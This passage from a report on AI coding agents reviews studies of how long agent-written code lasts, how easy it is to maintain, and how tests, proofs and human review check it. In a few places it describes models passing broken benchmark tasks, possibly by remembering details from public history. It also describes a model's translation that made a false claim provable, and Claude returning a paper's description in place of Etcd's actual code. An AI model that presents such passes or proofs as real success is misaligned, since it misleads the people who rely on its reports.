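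Kraishan also measured churn, the number of later commits to that file for every 100 lines in the original change. The median was 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for people, but most of this difference comes from the size of the original changes. Claude Code's median pull request was 495 lines long, compared with 52 for people. Before dividing by length, Claude Code's files received only slightly fewer later commits than people's.

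Another approach is to measure how long individual lines last before someone changes them. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested how much the result depends on the method. The study tracked 854,139 lines from 215 repositories and varied nine choices, such as whether to count a renamed variable as a change.

Code from agents that developers supervise closely, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code under almost every method. For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on the method. In 15 of 22 analyses across repositories, Devin's lines seemed to last less time than human ones. That number fell to 3 when the researchers accounted for single commits that change thousands of lines in a project, since those lines aren't independent evidence. When they compared code within the same repositories, they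 found no difference, but they could have detected only a threefold or larger one.

Rahman and colleagues also applied the designs of five earlier studies to their own data, and a single change of method altered each result. Kraishan's figures for Devin call for similar caution because the study's tests did not account for the possibility that pull requests from the same project have similar outcomes.

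The reason for a change matters too. Simple keyword rules classified a commit labelled "fix" as a defect repair, although it only adjusted the style of 128 lines written by the coding agent Devin. After correcting for such errors, Rahman and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of later changes repaired defects, whether the original code came from people or agents. Even a correct count is hard to interpret, because code may last for years when it works well, when nobody uses it, or when everyone is afraid to touch it.

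### Architecture after projects adopt agents

A project could also deteriorate as a whole without any one change looking bad. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) examined this in 151 Java projects. Of these, 74 had started using coding agents, and the other 77 were similar projects with no visible signs of agent use. The researchers compared how the two groups changed over the same months, which removes the effect of lasting differences between projects.

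Architectural smells are structural problems, such as two packages that each depend on the other. In the six months after adoption, the number of smells rose by 1.1% relative to the comparison group. This is indistinguishable from no change, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 11%. Over the same period, the amount of code grew by 12.8% relative to that group.

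The projects had about as many smells (structural problems) as before but more code, so the number of smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7%. This drop does not show that agents improve architecture. Larsen and Moghaddam recommend reporting raw counts alongside any score that divides by size.

Larsen and Moghaddam contrast their result with a study by He and colleagues of 806 projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor, in which code complexity rose by 41% and warnings from static analysers by 30%. They suggest, but did not test, that the findings can both be true if agents write more complicated code inside each module but respect the boundaries between modules. Six months is also a short time for structural problems to build up, and the projects were established, with a structure for agents to follow.

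### When people make the next change

Borg and colleagues ran the most direct test with human programmers. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI assistants and some without. In the second, 75 other developers each received one of the resulting programs at random and extended it without AI.

Developers who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 minutes for those who inherited code written without AI. The 37-minute difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.56), and its 95% confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The resulting code had almost the same CodeHealth score in both groups, 8.49 and 8.44.

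The trial could reliably detect only large effects, so a moderate harm or benefit could have gone unnoticed. In late 2024, when it took place, participants mostly used tools such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, and none handed the whole task to an agent. A developer who reads and adjusts each suggestion may produce much more maintainable code than an agent working alone.

Developers who inherited AI-assisted code made an already complex function more complex in 55% of their solutions, compared with 31% in the other group, yet they showed no sign of taking longer. Either the extra complexity did not matter for this task, or it would cause problems only in a later one.

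### If AI maintains the code

Some people argue that maintainability will soon matter much less because AI will maintain the code. How maintainable code is depends partly on who changes it. People struggle with a 240-line function because they can't keep it all in mind, but a model can take in the whole function at once. If so, rules about tidy code help a kind of maintainer that projects will no longer need. An agent might not even have to understand the old code, because it could replace a component with one written from the specification and tests.

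Falling prices strengthen the argument. Suppose that tidying a module costs $20 today and would save $10 of agent work in the first year. At constant prices, the tidying pays for itself in two years. But if the price of agent work halves every year, the savings are $10, $5, $2.50 and so on, and their total never quite reaches $20. It would then be cheaper to leave the mess for later models. (The prices are invented, and the calculation assumes that the mess causes extra work but no failures.)

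The best evidence for this view comes from the SWE-Maintain benchmark. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, took 100 sequences of three changes from the history of 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third changes twice, once on top of the developers' earlier work and once on top of their own. The study used five coding systems, each with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and produced 1,996 pairs of results.

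On their own earlier work, agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks, almost the same as the average drop in CodeThread. When a success also required all the tests from earlier changes to pass, the gap grew to 14.0 points. The researchers then separated the cases by the state of the code that the agents had inherited from themselves:

| Code at the start of the task | Pairs | Success on developers' work | Success on agent's work |
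|---|---|---|---|
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

The disadvantage came from code that was already broken. When the agents' earlier work passed all its tests, they did at least as well on it as on the developers' work. Excluding tasks that the earlier changes had already solved and a few that the researchers could not check, the agents did 2.7 points better on their own work (95% confidence interval from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better). When agents succeeded on both versions, they used about the same number of tokens (the units of text that models process) on each. So the way the agents' code was written did not seem to make the next change harder for them.

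CodeThread's results are harder to reconcile with this view. An agent did the maintenance there too, and three of the four models did worse on agent code. The code had passed all the tests of existing behaviour, so known failures can't explain the gap.

Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. CodeThread's follow-on task always concerns the functions that the agent rewrote, while 55 of the 200 later tasks in SWE-Maintain do not depend on the earlier changes. Most of CodeThread's lost successes came from SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks often span several files, whereas the typical human change in SWE-Maintain was 17 lines in one file. Agent code that passes every earlier test also tends to come from easier sequences, because success rates in those cases are higher even when the later work builds on the developers' code. SWE-Maintain also used newer models. Running both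 designs with the same models and tasks would show which differences matter.

In both studies, standard signs of untidy code failed to predict when an agent would do worse on agent-written code. The clearest known causes of trouble were faults in the code's behaviour, which earlier tests caught in SWE-Maintain and may have missed in CodeThread. The case for relaxing standards is therefore fairly strong for style and structure that only affect human readers, at least over a few changes, but weak for behaviour that nobody has written down.

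That also limits the plan to regenerate code instead of maintaining it. CodeThread's first step is a small version of that plan: an agent rewrites deleted functions from a detailed description and must pass the existing tests. Even then, some rewritten functions handled errors differently from the originals, and later work sometimes failed as a result. If an agent regenerated the invoice endpoint from its two original tests, nothing would require it to include the ownership check, even if someone had added the check to the old code. A team can safely discard code only if its important behaviour is recorded somewhere else.

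Even an agent that can work in messy code may leave bugs for the next agent. In one SWE-Maintain sequence, an agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3. The developers had defined replacements for the outdated Python 2 features once for the whole file, but the agent changed only the places that the task used. It later failed a task when working from its own version of the code, though it solved the same task when working from the developers' version. Checking the first change more thoroughly would probably have taken less work than leaving the problem for a later model to find.

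People still do much of the maintenance. Rahman and colleagues found that humans made most of the later changes to agent code by every method of counting, although the code came from earlier generations of agents. People who review an agent's changes also have to understand the surrounding code. Patel and colleagues did not test how well people make the follow-on change on agent code, because that would have required recruiting many developers. Borg's trial comes closest, but it tested code that people had written with an assistant. Projects that expect people to take over when an agent gets stuck therefore have little direct evidence of how much work that will take.

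## Extending what an automated check can verify

Programmers can enable a program to detect many hidden flaws by improving the tests, turning written rules into checks, or proving that the code has a certain property. A team needs to know how good its existing tests are before adding anything new.

### Tests that err in both directions

After OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro and then audited that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. Investigator agents examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher then made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had cleared. OpenAI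 estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

Some of the tests required details that weren't in the request, so they failed sound solutions. Others were too weak and let incomplete solutions pass. Engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%. Weak tests may be harder to notice because they produce no suspicious failure to investigate.

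The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model at 80.3% passes 587 tasks, but by these counts only 482 to 531 tasks were sound, so at least 56 of its passes, and perhaps more than 100, must have been on broken tasks. Weak tests could explain some of these passes. In other cases, the model may have guessed a detail the task left out or remembered it from the project's public history.

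A team can check its tests for both errors by running them on solutions it already knows to be sound or faulty. Sound solutions that take different approaches should all pass, and faulty ones should fail.

### Planting faults to find blind spots

Mutation testing produces the faulty solutions automatically. A tool makes one small change to the code, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign or deleting a condition, and runs the tests. It then restores the code and tries another change. If every test passes despite a change, the tests may miss faults in that part of the code.

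Suppose a tool plants 50 faults in the hypothetical web shop's billing code, and the tests catch 35. Someone then looks at the other 15. Three turn out to be harmless, such as swapping `invoice.net + tax` for `tax + invoice.net`, which gives the same total. Eight affect French or Spanish tax, but the tests use only German invoices. The last four remove a login requirement, which no test notices because every test logs in first. The usual score leaves out the harmless changes:

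mutation score = faults caught / (faults planted − harmless changes) = 35 / (50 − 3) ≈ 74%

The list of missed faults is more useful than the score because the team can see from it that the tests need French and Spanish invoices and a request from someone who has not logged in. A coverage report would have revealed the untested tax branches but not the login problem, since the tests run the line that requires a login but never check what happens when the user has not logged in.

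However, the tool can only alter code that exists. The original invoice endpoint has no ownership check to delete, so the tests could catch all 50 faults even though any customer could read anyone's invoices. Once someone adds the check, the tool can delete it and report whether a test fails. If none does, a later agent could remove the check without anyone noticing.

### Properties instead of examples

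A programmer who wants to test a sorting function might check that it turns [1, 3, 2] into [1, 2, 3]. In property-based testing, the programmer instead writes a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates many inputs in search of one that breaks it. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, use this rule for sorting:

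result[*i*] ≤ result[*i* + 1] for every position *i* except the last

Property-based tests, like ordinary ones, can be too weak. The ordering rule catches a function that leaves two numbers in the wrong order, but a function that always returned an empty list would pass, because an empty list has no numbers to put in order. The programmer therefore needs a second rule, that the result contains exactly the same numbers as the input.

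Maaz and colleagues built an agent that works out such rules from a function's name, its documentation and the code that uses it. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, on more than 100 popular Python packages and got 984 bug reports. Of the 50 reports they reviewed by hand, 56% described real bugs, and 32% described real bugs that were also worth reporting to the maintainers. When the model ranked all the reports, 86% of the top-scoring ones were valid.

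One of the bugs was in NumPy, a library for numerical computing. A function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution sometimes returned negative values, although the distribution, by its mathematical definition, contains only positive ones. The agent also reported that a function for calculating the date of Easter returned days other than Sunday for some years in the Julian calendar. Only the maintainers could settle what the right property was, and they replied that this behavior was intended because the function involves two calendar systems.

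For the web shop, a programmer could write the rule that customers receive only their own invoices. The tool would then try many combinations of customers and invoices. The programmer would still have to think of the rule, but not each case.

### Turning project rules into programs

Many projects list their rules in files such as `AGENTS.md`, which agents read but don't always follow. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system that turns these rules into automated checks. An ordinary program first splits the file into separate rules and records the headings above each one. A language model uses those headings to rewrite each rule so that it makes sense on its own. For example, an instruction under the heading "Backend" to use a certain testing tool should apply only to the backend. An agent then writes a check for each rule. Some checks intercept forbidden commands before they run, and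 others search the code for forbidden patterns.

For rules about a project's structure, ContextCov builds a dependency graph, which has a point for each module and an arrow from each module to every module it imports. One of Sharma's examples is Microsoft's code editor VS Code, whose instructions describe layers running from `base` (general utilities) through `platform` and `editor` to `workbench` (the main application). In a layered design, code normally imports only from its own layer or a lower one. If the layers have numbers from 0 for `base` to 3 for `workbench`, every arrow must satisfy:

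layer of the importing module ≥ layer of the imported module

An import from `workbench` into `base` breaks this rule even if the program works perfectly. A script can check every import in moments, and can also find modules that depend on each other in a circle.

Another VS Code rule forbids a component from using another component's storage keys, the names under which that other component saves its settings. The graph can't reveal a violation, because the offending code may not import anything from the other component. ContextCov leaves such rules to a judge model and only issues a warning. In Sharma's evaluation, 93 of the 788 checks were of this kind.

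The evaluation used GPT-5.2 on 300 tasks from 12 Python projects. With feedback from the checks, the agent's final code had no violations in 88.3% of tasks, compared with 67.0% when it only had the written rules. This comparison favours ContextCov because the same checks provided both the feedback and the score. The agent solved 57.3% of the tasks with the checks and 53.0% without them, so following the rules did not seem to make it worse at solving tasks.

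The checks make mistakes. They reported 5,435 violations in the projects' existing code. People examined a sample of 384 and confirmed 83%, so about one alarm in six was false. The sample doesn't measure how many violations the checks missed. ContextCov also interprets vague rules strictly. If a file requires agents to use the package manager pnpm, ContextCov blocks three alternatives everywhere, even if the author meant the rule for only one folder. Sharma argues that such false alarms are useful because they push developers to write clearer rules.

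Feiz Deilami (2026) notes in *ArchGuard-APR* that dependency graphs can also miss connections that arise only when the program runs, and that they show whether code follows the stated architecture but not whether that architecture is right. Running a new check on the existing code at least shows whether the project already follows its own rule.

Some design rules are hard to turn into an exact check. For example, the web shop could forbid the text `EUR` outside the file that defines `format_amount`. This check would catch the agent's own formatting code, but not a version that used the symbol `€`. Like the structural scripts in Needle in the Repo, it would look for a sign of duplicated code.

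### Keeping a rejected solution from returning

Some rules emerge only when an expert rejects a solution that seemed fine. If the reason stays in a chat or a review comment, the next agent may propose the same solution. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (Castle and Rubeck, 2026) describes a way to record such decisions so that agents must respect them. The person in charge approves the correct result for the case and the narrowest general rule that explains it. The rule goes into a document about how the program should behave, and selected cases become automated tests. Every later version must pass those tests, and a person or a model compares its results with the written rules. The rules are needed because each test covers only one case. For instance, a test based on Django's abandoned `distinct()` fix would cover only the data type it used.

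Castle and Rubeck tried the method on a small invented application with GPT-5.4-mini. Of 14 cases, 8 exposed a missing or mistaken rule and went into the record. A program built from the recorded examples alone passed all 8, as did a program rebuilt from the written rules. On 21 new cases, the program built from examples passed 14 and the one rebuilt from rules passed 17. The test used only one model and one order of cases, so this difference could easily be due to chance. Even the better program failed four new cases, so passing every recorded case does not guarantee that a program will handle new ones correctly.

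### Proofs that cover every input

Tests can try only some of the possible inputs, while formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover all of them. Someone first writes a specification, a precise statement of what must be true of the program. For the invoice endpoint, it might be:

for every user *u* and invoice number *n*, if the endpoint returns invoice *n* to *u*, then *u* owns invoice *n*

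A person or a model then writes a proof that the code meets the specification, and a small program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the ones before. The original endpoint doesn't meet the specification, so nobody could prove that it does.

The checker makes it safe to accept proofs from an unreliable author. The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model produces nonsense, because the checker will reject the proof and the model can try again. People don't have to read the proof, however long it is.

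Until recently, writing proofs took too much work for most projects. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which has only about 8,700 lines of C code but took experts years to verify. Language models have changed this. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

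The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any make it crash. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected result of each fuzz test into a statement about all inputs up to a certain size. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq verified them. The proofs came to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). The work took a few weeks. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years and patched some of the code.

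EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the exact scope of the proofs:

| | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 239 programs that fuzz tests use to call the 123 libraries | Code that those programs never reach |
| Inputs | Every input smaller than 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Behaviour | The program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check | Wrong results that cause none of these |
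| Machine | A mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, with one thread and a fixed amount of memory | Other processors, programs with several threads, and any errors in the model |

An image library that decoded every photo upside down could still satisfy these proofs. So could a program that showed customers each other's invoices.

A more detailed specification lets a proof establish more. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents proved important security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One of these is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys can't use them to read earlier messages. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of how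 the processor works. An error in one of these lines could make the proofs that depend on it misleading.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A proof checker can't tell whether a specification expresses what people want. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification services, describe an example from a benchmark called FaithformBench. A model had to translate a deliberately false piece of algebra into formal language:

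if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x* + 2) = 51

If 3^*x* = 5, the correct answer for 3^(*x* + 2) is 45, because 3^(*x* + 2) is 9 times 3^*x*. But the model's translation made *x* a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, because 3^1 is 3 and 3^2 is already 9. A claim about every number that meets an impossible condition is logically true, because no such number exists to contradict it. The translation therefore turned a false claim into one that a model could prove.

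A specification can also be too narrow. Suppose the web shop's specification requires only that customers who request their own invoices get the correct total. The original endpoint could meet it, because the specification does not cover requests for other people's invoices.

People make similar mistakes. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark in which a model must write a specification, a program and a proof. Of its 161 human-written specifications, 80 were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted all 80 findings. In 13 other tasks, the plain-language description had more than one reasonable interpretation, so even a careful author could have chosen a meaning the requester did not intend. An earlier automated test of the specifications had flagged only 18 tasks.

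A proof may also fail to cover the actual code when a model translates the program itself into formal language, because the proof then applies to the translation. Tolmach and Klaus report that researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how the database Etcd implements Raft, a method for keeping several computers in agreement. Claude essentially returned the description from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code.

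The Anthropic and Google DeepMind projects avoid this problem by proving statements about the compiled code that the machine runs. Even then, people have to trust the models of the processor and any operating system, as Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. Keles recommends naming the proved properties instead of calling a whole program "formally verified".

A team can test a specification before relying on it. Asking for one example that meets all its conditions would have exposed the problem with 3^*x* = 5. The team can also write faulty programs on purpose and check whether the specification rules them out. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* describes SWE-bench bugs for which a formal specification can tell the buggy code from the fixed code, although the projects' own tests can't. But such a specification is much easier to write once someone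 has found the bug.

### What nobody can write down in advance

All these methods need someone to state what the program should do, or at least to recognise a correct statement of it. Logic bugs, in which software breaks unwritten rules about how it should work, are therefore especially hard to catch. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that they rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. The paper tests four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. A model can often guess an unwritten rule from the surrounding code, but as the Easter example shows, someone who knows the program's purpose may have to confirm it.

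Sometimes the rule does not exist yet. The web shop might prove that only an invoice's owner can read it, then start selling to companies. Someone would have to decide whether a company's accountant may read invoices for a colleague's orders. Until then, the proof would guarantee a rule the shop may no longer want.

Other decisions depend on taste or on plans for the project. Keles contrasts databases, whose correct behaviour people can define fairly precisely, with user interfaces, which also depend on users' wishes and aesthetic choices. The same is true of much software design. A program can check that the web shop keeps its tax rates in one shared table, but not whether one rate per country is the right design. That depends on whether the shop plans to sell books or food, which many countries tax at lower rates.

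## Human review of more work than people can read

An automated check can enforce a rule about who may read an invoice, but somebody, such as a human reviewer, has to notice when the rule is missing or out of date. Reviewers can also question the request or reject a working change that takes the project in the wrong direction. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), a paper on the reliability and cost of software built with agents, lists other purposes of review, such as spreading knowledge of the code through a team and establishing who is responsible for it. A team that merges unread code loses these benefits even if the code has no flaws.

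### Time, attention and understanding

Review takes time and attention because the reviewer has to understand code that someone else wrote. An agent's code can be harder to judge than a colleague's, according to *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026), a post by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. A reviewer usually knows which parts of the system a colleague understands well and which they tend to rush, and can ask about anything odd. A language model's code has the same confident style throughout, so the reviewer can't tell which lines were guesses. The safe response is to read every line closely, which becomes impractical as changes grow.

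Many reviewers don't understand every detail of the AI-generated code they review, judging by a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if people think human reviewers can't keep up. Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* that 82% of respondents said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understood the code's intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests, which adds almost nothing to the automated checks. Only 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the architecture and how far a failure could spread.

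### More pull requests for each reviewer

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The developers got there in the tenth month, but review changed along the way:

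| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Each developer's own use of AI accounts for roughly a 1.5-fold increase in pull requests. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 for all developers at once, and He et al. can't tell how much of it AI caused.

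Across the company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment as before. For every 100 pull requests before the target, people commented on about 39 and left 11 unreviewed. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every earlier 100, and people commented on about 65 of them and left 99 unreviewed. Reviewers did more work in total, but the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

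Other companies seem to have responded differently. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from an analytics platform to compare software firms before and after they adopted AI tools. In the August version, which covers 718 firms, coding agents raised the number of pull requests by 23% and the lines of code by 30%. Reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Finished work, measured by the number of tasks that firms marked as resolved, did not rise significantly.

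Woodruff's November update, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026), covers 655 firms and data up to August 2026. It reports that pull requests rose by 35.7% and resolved tasks by 13.7%, though the second increase is only borderline significant. The time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. Firms moved work from coding to review, but they can't easily fix the shortage of reviewers by hiring, because people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews.

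Woodruff sees the delay as a sign that review works, since reviewers are catching poor changes and sending them back. The higher share of revisions supports this. But Woodruff admits that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most. The two studies also conflict less than they seem to. At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests that received a written comment also took longer. The slowest tenth of these took at least 73 hours in 2026, up from about 63 before volume rose. The company shortened its overall queue by sending a smaller share of changes through that kind of review.

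The decline in detailed review may not be specific to teams that use agents. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) studied 669 developers in 103 code repositories and found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after developers began using agents, but the same happened in repositories without agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in the repositories of AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines fell by 64% for pull requests that used AI and by 54% for the rest. Longer changes could explain part of this, because the rate falls when reviewers write the same number of comments on more code.

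### Why faster coding adds so little finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. They attribute the difference to human bottlenecks and estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value well below 1 means that each is of little use without more of the other. A standard economic formula shows the effect. Let *A* and *H* be the amounts of AI and human work relative to the starting level, and suppose for illustration that both matter equally:

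output = (½·*A*^(−3) + ½·*H*^(−3))^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. If AI work rises by 180%, so that *A* is 2.8, and human work stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI work could not raise it by more than 26%.

Companies therefore have a strong motive to speed up review. In a simulation by Chen and Stratton that Woodruff describes, software output rises by 58% by 2031 if review continues at its present pace and by 341% if review speeds up as fast as coding does. Such five-year forecasts are speculative. Managers who reward quick approvals will get them, either because reviewers become more efficient or because they read less.

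### Reverts and slow-acting flaws

At the company with the doubling target, the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise. Developers also did not open an unusual number of bug fixes in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and it reasonably supports that limited claim.

Reverts are a poor measure of flaws that take longer to cause trouble. In the hypothetical web shop, nobody would revert the invoice endpoint for its security hole until someone discovered the hole. The duplicate formatting code might never cause a revert. The tax rates would become a problem when the shop started selling in Italy, and by then a programmer would probably add a line instead of undoing the whole change. Reverts also don't measure declines like the increase in code complexity that He and others found in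 their earlier study of Cursor.

Growth in the number of merged changes can also make the revert rate understate the share that were bad. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes in January and reverts 20 of them in April, when it merges 1,500 more. April's revert rate is 1.3%, although 2% of January's changes were bad. If people read less code, they may also find fewer reasons to revert it. According to Woodruff, the number of bug reports did not change significantly in the data from 655 firms, but this measure has some of the same weaknesses because users can report only what they notice.

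A company can avoid the problem of growth by tracking each month's changes for the same length of time. Someone has to read some of the merged code to find flaws that have not yet caused trouble.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a reviewer chooses *n* merged changes at random, reads them carefully and finds no serious flaw. If a fraction *p* of all changes have one, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, the highest flaw rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

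(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If reviewers read a random sample of n changes and find no serious flaws, they can be 95% confident that the rate of serious flaws is at most about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. As many as 10% of the changes could still be seriously flawed after 30 clean reviews, and as many as 1% after 300. This bound depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the project, so a team that merges 5,000 changes can learn a lot by reading 300 of them. But a rate of 1% would still mean 50 serious flaws in the 5,000 changes.

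Reviewing a sample of changes works poorly for rare disasters. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one change in 10,000 exposes customers' data, reviewers would need to check about 30,000 changes and find no exposure. The sample must also be chosen at random. If the reviewer picks short changes, or changes whose authors asked for help, the result applies only to changes of that kind.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer notices every serious flaw. A team can test this by planting known flaws in code under review, as in mutation testing, and removing them before anyone merges the code. If a reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted flaws, the estimated detection rate is 60%. The chance of a clean sample is then (1 − 0.6*p*)^*n*, and the bound rises from 3/*n* to 5/*n*. With 300 clean reviews, the bound is about 1.7% instead of 1%.

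Twenty planted flaws give only a rough estimate of the reviewer's true detection rate, which could be from about 40% to 80%. The planted flaws also have to resemble real ones, because someone who spots most of the swapped plus and minus signs may still overlook a missing permission check.

### Estimating what two reviewers missed

A second reviewer makes it possible to estimate how many flaws were missed, without planting any. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Suppose two people review the same code separately. Ana finds 20 flaws and Ben finds 15, including 10 that Ana also found, so together they have found 25. Ben found half of the flaws that Ana found. If he also found about half of all the flaws, the code has about 30, and about 5 are still undiscovered.

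Ben found 10 of Ana's 20 flaws, or half. If he was equally good at finding all the others, his 15 flaws are half of the total, which must be 30. In general:

estimated total = (flaws Ana found × flaws Ben found) / flaws both found = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

That leaves 5 flaws that neither reviewer found. The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. If the reviewers had found only 8 flaws in common, the estimated total would be 37.5, with about 10 found by neither.

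The calculation assumes that a flaw Ana has found is no easier for Ben to find than any other. In practice, some flaws are easier for everyone to find than others. Suppose the code also contains 10 violations of an unwritten design rule that neither reviewer knows. Ana and Ben would still find 20 and 15 flaws, with 10 in common, and estimate a total of 30. The true total would be 40, and they would have missed 15 flaws instead of 5.

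Shared blind spots push the estimate down because flaws that both reviewers miss don't affect the overlap. People with the same training or the same incomplete description of the task are likely to share blind spots. If Ana looks mainly for security flaws and Ben for design flaws, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high. But dividing the work this way may find more flaws, so a team has to decide whether that matters more than an accurate estimate.

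METR's maintainers disagreed with some of their own projects' past decisions, so two reviewers may differ on what counts as a flaw. They need to agree on that before they compare the flaws each has found.

### Where to spend review time

Random samples are useful for measuring quality, but most review time should go to changes that could do serious damage. A simple way to compare them is:

expected saving per hour = chance of a flaw × chance of finding it × cost of the flaw / hours of review

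Suppose a change to the web shop's invoice permissions has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that would cost €50,000, and an hour's review has a 60% chance of finding it. The expected saving from that hour is €1,500. A new help page might have a 20% chance of containing a €20 mistake, which a reviewer would find 90% of the time in five minutes. The expected saving there is about €43 per hour of review. The permissions change is worth reviewing first, although the help page is four times as likely to be wrong.

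A team can agree in advance on categories of changes to review closely. In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents said reviewers did not consistently know which changes needed closer scrutiny. Harjot Gill, the chief executive of CodeRabbit, told Kerner that an engineer who owns the relevant area should review changes to payments, permissions, database structure and shared interfaces, whoever wrote them. A poor choice in a shared interface affects all the code that uses it, not just one function, and becomes hard to reverse.

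*Beyond Code Generation* recommends adding layers of protection as risk increases. For a dangerous change, these can include separate tests, security checks, review by the code's owner and a canary release, which goes to a small group of users first. The paper argues that requiring a person to read every line would limit agents' output to what people can review. CodeRabbit merges most of its own low-risk changes without human review, according to Gill, and tracks the defects that each engineer introduces. If an engineer merges risky changes without asking for review, a person reviews that engineer's work until the record improves.

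A system that selects changes for review by their apparent risk and the engineer's record can fail without anyone noticing, because a change that looks harmless may not be, and the record includes only the defects that someone found. A team should therefore set aside time to read a random sample of the changes it considers low-risk. Otherwise it can't tell whether it is classifying them correctly.

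Reading a plan before the agent writes code can save more time than reading the result. The plan for the invoice endpoint might have been three sentences long: check that the customer is logged in, find the invoice, and return the total with tax. A maintainer could have noticed in a minute that the plan did not check who owned the invoice, and mentioned `format_amount` as well. But an agent may not follow the plan, so someone still has to compare the code with it.

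Smaller changes should also help, because a reviewer can hold a short change in mind and is less tempted to skim it, though none of these studies tested this directly. In the LeadDev survey, 67% of respondents reported that pull requests had grown. However, splitting a change can hide its design, since each piece may look reasonable while the whole duplicates something that already exists. A reviewer who has approved the overall plan can better judge the pieces.

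### One engineer and a million lines

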